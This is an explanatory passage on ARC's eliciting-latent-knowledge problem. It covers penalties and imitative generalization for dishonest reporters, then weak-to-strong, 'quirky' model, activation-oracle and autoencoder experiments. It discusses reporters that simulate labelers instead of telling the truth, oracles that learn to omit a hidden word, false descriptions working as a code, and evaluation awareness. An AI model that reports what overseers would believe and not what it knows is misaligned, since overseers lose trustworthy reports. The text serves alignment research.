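Penalties could be useful even if the reporter they select is dishonest. Christiano and colleagues say they would be happy to show only that honesty is a useful strategy for a reporter, not that it is the best one. The best reporter would then contain instructions for direct translation, even if it didn't always follow them. Christiano and colleagues think this might deal with the hardest part of the problem, finding any task for which direct translation is the answer.

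For example, the reporter that stops early has two conditions. One is that the diamond will really stay in the room, and checking that requires translation. The other is a trick that saves time. If developers knew the trick, they could search for a function that answers well and earns a low penalty when combined with it. If the best combination uses translation, replacing the translator with a human simulator would give a worse score. Developers could then remove the trick and keep the translator.

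In general, nobody will know the tricks beforehand, because they depend on details of the predictor, the labelers and the training data. Christiano and colleagues suggest finding them with imitative generalization, which would work like this:

1. People, with AI help, play the reporter's training game. They try to match the labels while keeping the penalty low.
2. Training searches for information that helps them play well. This should include the translation rules along with any tricks.
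3. Developers ask the same people to stop playing the game and use the information to give the best answers they can.

The last step relies on people doing what the developers ask. A bad reporter found by gradient descent would keep using its tricks, but people who understand the rules can tell which rules describe the diamond and which only save time.

The first part of this hope is to improve the penalties until a typical bad reporter is an optimizer that uses knowledge of translation along with other strategies. Christiano and colleagues call this "plausible (though still <50%)". They are most hopeful about combining the penalties on downstream variables and computation time with consistency checks. They give no odds for the rest of the plan, which would also have to succeed.

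The main obstacle is that people need the information in a form they can use. Gradient descent can build a trick into a network in whatever form takes the fewest resources. Writing the same trick down for a person may take more resources, and then the human players would do worse than an ordinary reporter. People's existing knowledge should help them, and Christiano and colleagues found it intuitively plausible that a very well-designed process would do better than gradient descent alone. But they didn't know whether they could make imitative generalization work in practice.

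Christiano and colleagues allow that the bad reporter might also contain only information from which it can work out how to translate, rather than a finished translator. If it searches for a method each time someone asks a question, a time penalty may not control what the search finds. The fastest search probably tries methods that are easy to specify, which could include simulating a labeler.

Finally, extraction depends on which rival reporter training selects. A mixed reporter contains translation rules only for the modes it translates, so its rules for burglars wouldn't help with the memory attack. A self-reasoning reporter or a learned shortcut may contain no translation rules. Developers would first have to make these rivals fail on the training set, or penalize them enough that a reporter containing a translator does better.

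## What do trained networks learn when labels and truth come apart?

Experiments can partly settle which reporter the training process selects. Since 2023, researchers have trained capable networks on labels from weaker or mistaken sources and checked whether the networks copied the mistakes.

In ARC's problem every training label is correct, but in most of these experiments some labels are wrong, so a network that copies the labels has a lower loss than one that answers truthfully. If a network answers correctly anyway, copying was probably hard for it to learn. A network that copies may do so because copying took few resources, or only because it fit the labels better.

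### Strong students with weak supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small language models as stand-ins for human labelers. They fine-tuned a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, mistakes included. A larger model, the student, then trained on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do. Their main measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

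(student − supervisor) / (best − supervisor)

A student that copies its supervisor perfectly recovers nothing, and one that does as well as if every label had been correct recovers 100%.

Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but the margin depended on the task. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, the share ranged from almost zero with the smallest supervisors to over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. When predicting which ChatGPT responses people preferred, students usually recovered only about 10%.

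The students copied some mistakes. They often agreed with their supervisor on more questions than the supervisor got right, so they must have shared some of its wrong answers. Copying increased with training. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the share recovered by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. Burns and colleagues expect that, with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the labels would become a perfect copy of its supervisor.

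Larger students, however, agreed with their supervisor's mistakes less often than small students did, although they had more capacity to fit them. This seems to be only limited evidence against the worry that a more capable system will find it easier to simulate its labelers, because the labelers here were small language models. Nothing in a large model's pretraining teaches it to predict a small model's mistakes, but it does learn a lot about people, as Centaur's predictions of human choices suggest. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that their results may be too optimistic about systems that learn from human labels.

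They also tried to discourage copying. The method that worked best on the language tasks added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes.

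Burns and colleagues found that neither stronger weight decay nor restricting the student to small adapters brought a significant improvement. Weight decay pushes parameters toward zero, much like the penalty on squared parameters in ARC's sample code. The researchers point out that such penalties could matter more when the student is good at fitting its supervisor's labels, which is the case that worries ARC.

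### Making mistakes easy or hard to copy

Burns and colleagues varied how hard the supervisor was to copy, to test whether that difficulty explained these results. They recorded a model's activations on science questions as a long list of numbers and trained simple linear classifiers on them. Each supervisor used only the first part of the list. Its student used a longer part, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra numbers. Students in this setting hardly improved on their supervisors and copied many of their mistakes.

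The researchers then made equally accurate labels with random mistakes. No student can predict random mistakes, and the students became substantially more accurate than their labels. In a third version, the researchers added random mistakes to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 numbers. The student averaged out the random mistakes but kept the systematic ones, so it ended up about as accurate as the supervisor's original labels.

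In another test, the researchers made copying trivial by adding the supervisor's verdict to each question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student no longer needed to model the supervisor, since it only had to repeat the verdict in the prompt. On average, students recovered 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. With the confidence term, they recovered about 5%, compared with about 80% on the original tasks.

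Students also seem to pick up mistakes faster when a short rule describes them. When the researchers put all the wrong labels on the longest questions, so that the rule was "wrong if long", students picked up the mistakes much faster than they picked up the same number of mistakes made by a small model.

So networks readily copy a source when copying is easy. These tests can't show that they would do so if every label were correct, because repeating a wrong label also lowers the student's loss. In another experiment from the same paper, which used only correct labels, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on the solutions to easy chess puzzles, with rating cutoffs from 800 to 1300, and tested them on puzzles rated 2000 or more. The models often improved on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher, but on the hard puzzles they did about as well as before the training, or slightly worse. Perhaps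 they learned which moves tend to solve easy puzzles, as a self-reasoning reporter might learn rules that are only good enough for its training questions. Or the training may have had little ability left to draw out on the hard puzzles.

Training on faulty labels can also make the truth easier to find inside a network. A linear classifier trained on correct labels was 72% accurate on the original model's activations. After the model trained on its supervisor's labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%, close to the 82% the model achieved when trained only on correct labels. This gives some support to the idea of extracting a translator from a bad reporter. But the classifier needed correct labels, which developers wouldn't have for undetectable tampering.

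### Why students might not copy

Later theories explain the students' success in several ways. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) cites one framework in which the student improves on its supervisor because it is unable to fit the supervisor's mistakes. Another group of theories starts from an inequality that *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives as

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε).

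The misfit measures how much the student's predictions differ from the supervisor's labels, and ε is a remainder term. In a hypothetical case where the supervisor's error is 0.30, the misfit is 0.10 and ε is 0.02, the student's error is at most 0.30 − 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.22. A student that copies the supervisor perfectly has zero misfit, so the inequality does not guarantee any improvement.

Disagreeing with the supervisor isn't enough, though. These analyses often assume that the student can represent the function that gives the true answers. For a reporter, this means it is big enough to be a direct translator, so analyses that make this assumption leave out the possibility that direct translation takes more parameters than the reporter has.

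*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three common explanations: the student can represent more than its teacher, it has stronger or different regularization, or it stops training before it has learned the teacher's errors. The last would give little reassurance about a reporter. A student that stops early may answer well only because it hasn't yet learned to copy those errors, and longer training could undo the benefit.

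Developers who choose among labelers may also have to consider which mistakes the reporter can learn. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student filters out part of its supervisors' errors, and only the rest affects what it learns. The best supervisor may therefore differ from one student to another. By this reasoning, a fairly accurate labeler with predictable mistakes could produce a worse reporter than a less accurate one with erratic mistakes.

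### A model that gives Bob the wrong answers

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models that can answer a question correctly but sometimes give a different answer. They fine-tuned language models on 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, with labels that were correct when the prompt included the name Alice and followed a mistaken rule when it included the name Bob. One such rule was that a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.

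The researchers then trained probes, simple linear classifiers that read a model's activations at one layer, using only easy questions with Alice's name. The model's answers to these questions match the truth, so a probe could learn to report either what is true or what the model is about to say, much as ARC's reporter could learn to translate or to simulate. The researchers used hard questions with Bob's name to test which one each probe had learned.

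On these questions, the best type of probe recovered 75% of the difference between a probe that follows Bob's errors and one that follows the model's knowledge. When the researchers did not restrict training to easy questions, the figure was 89%. The 75% average conceals differences among the datasets:

| Question | Bob's rule | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Is it east of Greenwich? | 92% |
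| Is this review positive? | Does it contain a word from a list of positive words? | 92% |
| Is this the sum of two numbers? | Is it the true sum with the first digit raised by one? | 81% |
| Is this the answer to a science question? | Does it appear in the accompanying passage? | 40% |

All of these rules are short, so Bob should be easy to simulate. But for addition, the model has to compute the true sum before it can get Bob's answer, so a simulator of Bob would also contain the true sum. That can't explain the results for hemispheres or reviews, where Bob's rules don't refer to the correct answer. In those cases, the model may still represent the truth because it also has to answer Alice correctly.

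Two datasets, on capitals and authors, did not work as planned because the models had difficulty learning Bob's errors from the labels. Bob thinks a city is a capital if it is the largest in its region, and applying that rule requires knowing how big the other cities are. Even a short rule can be hard to learn if it depends on facts that the network can't readily access.

In the middle layers, probes mostly tracked the truth whatever name was in the prompt, but in later layers they sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well as at any other on the kind of question it was trained on. This resembles ARC's proposal to favor reporters that branch off from the predictor early. The approach works here because the truth is available in earlier layers than the answer the model gives Bob. None of the 12 datasets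 contains anything like ARC's counterexample, in which a robber tampers with the camera before the theft.

Mallen and colleagues also tried two methods that search for a consistent pattern in the activations instead of learning from labels. One looks for a probe whose probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to about one. These probes rarely followed the model's output, which is encouraging for consistency checks. But each method recovered only 54% of the difference when trained on easy questions with Alice's name. When trained on all the questions, including Bob's, they recovered 15% and 36%.

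### Reporters that read activations

A probe answers one fixed question, but other researchers have built reporters in ARC's literal sense, which take a model's activations and a question in English and reply in English. Pan and colleagues named this task LatentQA in 2024. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained reporters to answer a wider range of questions. An activation oracle is a copy of the target model with an adapter. The researchers run the target on a text, take its activations from one layer, and add them to the oracle's own activations at placeholder words in a prompt such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

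The oracle's training set had about a million examples. In some, the oracle answered questions about the target's instructions. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text or predicted the words before or after the ones it had activations for. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took only 10 hours on a high-end graphics processor, so if the oracle learned to translate, translation was easy to learn in this case.

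The oracle could instead have learned to reconstruct the text from the activations and then answer from its own general knowledge, a strategy researchers call text inversion. This is possible because a person could give many of the training answers after reading the text. In ARC's terms, reconstructing the text is observation extraction, and the rest is inference from what a person would see. Such an oracle would be very similar to the human simulator.

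*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether text inversion could explain the success of earlier readers. The questions included which currency a country uses. A reader trained for LatentQA answered correctly 64% of the time from the activations of the language model Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 did equally well when given only the text. With another model, Ministral, the reader scored 61%, while the model itself scored 68% from the text alone.

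They also trained a network on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from activations. An ordinary language model given only the reconstructions matched or beat the reader on four of the six kinds of question. The activations therefore contained enough of the text that a reader could extract it and ignore everything else in them.

Li and colleagues separated the target's knowledge from the reader's by inventing people with attributes such as favorite foods and sports, and training only the target on their biographies. When the foods and sports were invented too, the readers got every answer wrong. In another version, the attributes were real but shuffled, so they no longer matched what one might guess from a person's name. A reader was then better at giving the stereotypical answers than the ones the target had learned.

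In the reverse test, the reader had learned the invented facts and the target hadn't. A reader that reported what the target had learned should have scored zero, but the LatentQA reader gave the invented answers 12–45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers may have matched by chance, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. Still, the reader seems to have used facts from its own training, as a text inverter would.

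Karvonen and colleagues had more success with their version of the shuffled test. Their oracles answered about 14% of questions correctly for openly available models, compared with 5% for an untrained reader. For Claude Haiku 3.5, they answered 35% correctly. The text contained only a person's name, and the oracle had never seen the biographies, so the improvement probably came from the target's activations. In another test, targets had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. These oracles apparently did some translation, though not reliably. They also tend to answer even when unsure.

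#### Questions that text inversion can't answer

Developers can choose training questions that make text inversion less useful. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) had a language model split a target model's written reasoning into two parts and write a question about the second. The oracle received activations from the first part only. The question had to be hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from what the target model was already representing.

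Replacing the old questions with these raised the oracle's score from 0.244 to 0.310 on a test suite where chance scores 0. With three further changes to the training, it reached 0.435. The method works because the second part of the reasoning soon reveals the answer, so it wouldn't produce labels for a theft that nobody ever discovers.

Researchers already use oracles for questions that have no such check. For example, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses them to study whether a model believes it is in an evaluation or in real use.

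#### A reader that learned to leave out a word

Training can also go wrong in ways other than copying. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on models that each hid a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon". An oracle trained on the model hiding "leaf" became worse at finding that word. In the clearest results, such oracles named the hidden word 35% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with a different secret and 94% for an oracle trained on the original model.

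Probes could still find the word inside the oracle, so the oracle had the information but its answer did not reflect it. The oracle may have learned to disregard the word because it was present throughout training and so did not help distinguish one example from another. If so, a reporter for the SmartVault could learn to disregard a kind of tampering that was present in all its training cases, which would make it dishonest without simulating anyone.

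#### False descriptions that work

An activation oracle needs training questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids this need by using two language models. The first, a verbalizer, describes an activation in words. The second, a reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to label what the activation means.

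The researchers still use labels at the start, first training both models on summaries that Claude wrote from the text without seeing the activations. The reward doesn't require a description to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions usually get the theme of a text right but can invent details.

They also found that the descriptions mention being tested more often when the target is reading a test than when it is reading real conversations. We would expect this if the descriptions reported the target's beliefs, but a verbalizer could produce the same pattern by reconstructing the text and independently classifying whether it looked like a test.

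*How robust are natural language autoencoders* recounts what happened when the initial labels were false on purpose. Claude had to write descriptions in which every statement was wrong, and the two models trained on those before the usual training for reconstruction. Another version of Claude later judged how many of the verbalizer's claims were plausible descriptions of the text. Reconstruction is the fraction of the variation in the activations that the second model recovers:

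| Initial descriptions | Reconstruction before → after | Plausible claims before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 → 0.70 | 21% → 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 → 0.68 | 0.08% → 0.7% |

The false descriptions carried almost as much information as the ordinary ones. They may have worked as a code, because false statements about a text can still vary regularly with the text. They also contained some truth, since Claude nearly always quoted the final word correctly. A verbalizer trained only on the paragraph about that word reached 0.67.

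Training did remove additions that carried no information. When every initial description ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed," the verbalizer dropped the sentence within the first 12% of training. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, or pieces of words, which created pressure to cut a sentence that never changed. That pressure did little to eliminate falsehoods.

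### Costs that the experiments don't separate

Nearly all of these networks learned from text that people wrote, so concepts like "northern hemisphere" or "positive review" were probably easy to find in them. One experiment by Burns and colleagues partly avoids this problem. The student was a linear classifier on top of a vision network trained on images without labels, and the supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier. AlexNet was 56.6% accurate, the student 64.2%, and the same student trained on correct labels 74.9%. The student therefore recovered about 42% of the gap, even though its vision network was trained without the category names. But a linear classifier could find the categories easily, so the network's concepts can't have been very different from human ones.

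Li and colleagues came closer to testing an unfamiliar latent state when they trained a Ministral reader on Llama's activations. On each of the six kinds of question, it answered at most 20% correctly, while a Llama reader answered 41–84% correctly. Ministral could answer 45–85% correctly from the text alone, so the reader should have done much better if it had recovered the text. This fits the objection that extracting observations from an unfamiliar latent state also requires translation.

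This isn't conclusive, because a different kind of training did succeed across model families. T5, another language model, learned to reconstruct text from Llama's activations about as well as a Llama model did. But T5 trained on millions of passages, which also served as its labels. ARC's reporter trains on answers about the diamond and has no labels for what the labelers saw.

The sources of the labels are also much simpler than the labelers ARC has in mind. Bob follows one rule, the small supervisors answer in a single step, and Claude writes a short summary. None of them investigates a case for an hour, with or without AI assistants, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether the need for a long inference would keep a network from learning to simulate its labelers.

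None of these experiments varies the difficulties of simulation and translation independently. Burns and colleagues made the supervisor easier or harder to copy without changing how easy the truth was to find. Switching from Llama to Ministral made the truth harder to find, but also made the text harder to recover.

A version of the Game of Life could separate the two. The labeler would be a program, and researchers could set how many steps of inference it needs to reach a verdict. They could also change how large and irregular the objects' patterns are in the predictor's latent state, while keeping the block counts easy to read. They would train the reporter only on cases where the program is right, with a penalty on length or time, then test it on cases where the program is wrong. By changing one setting at a time, they could see where training switches from translation to simulation, and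 whether that matches the point implied by ARC's argument.
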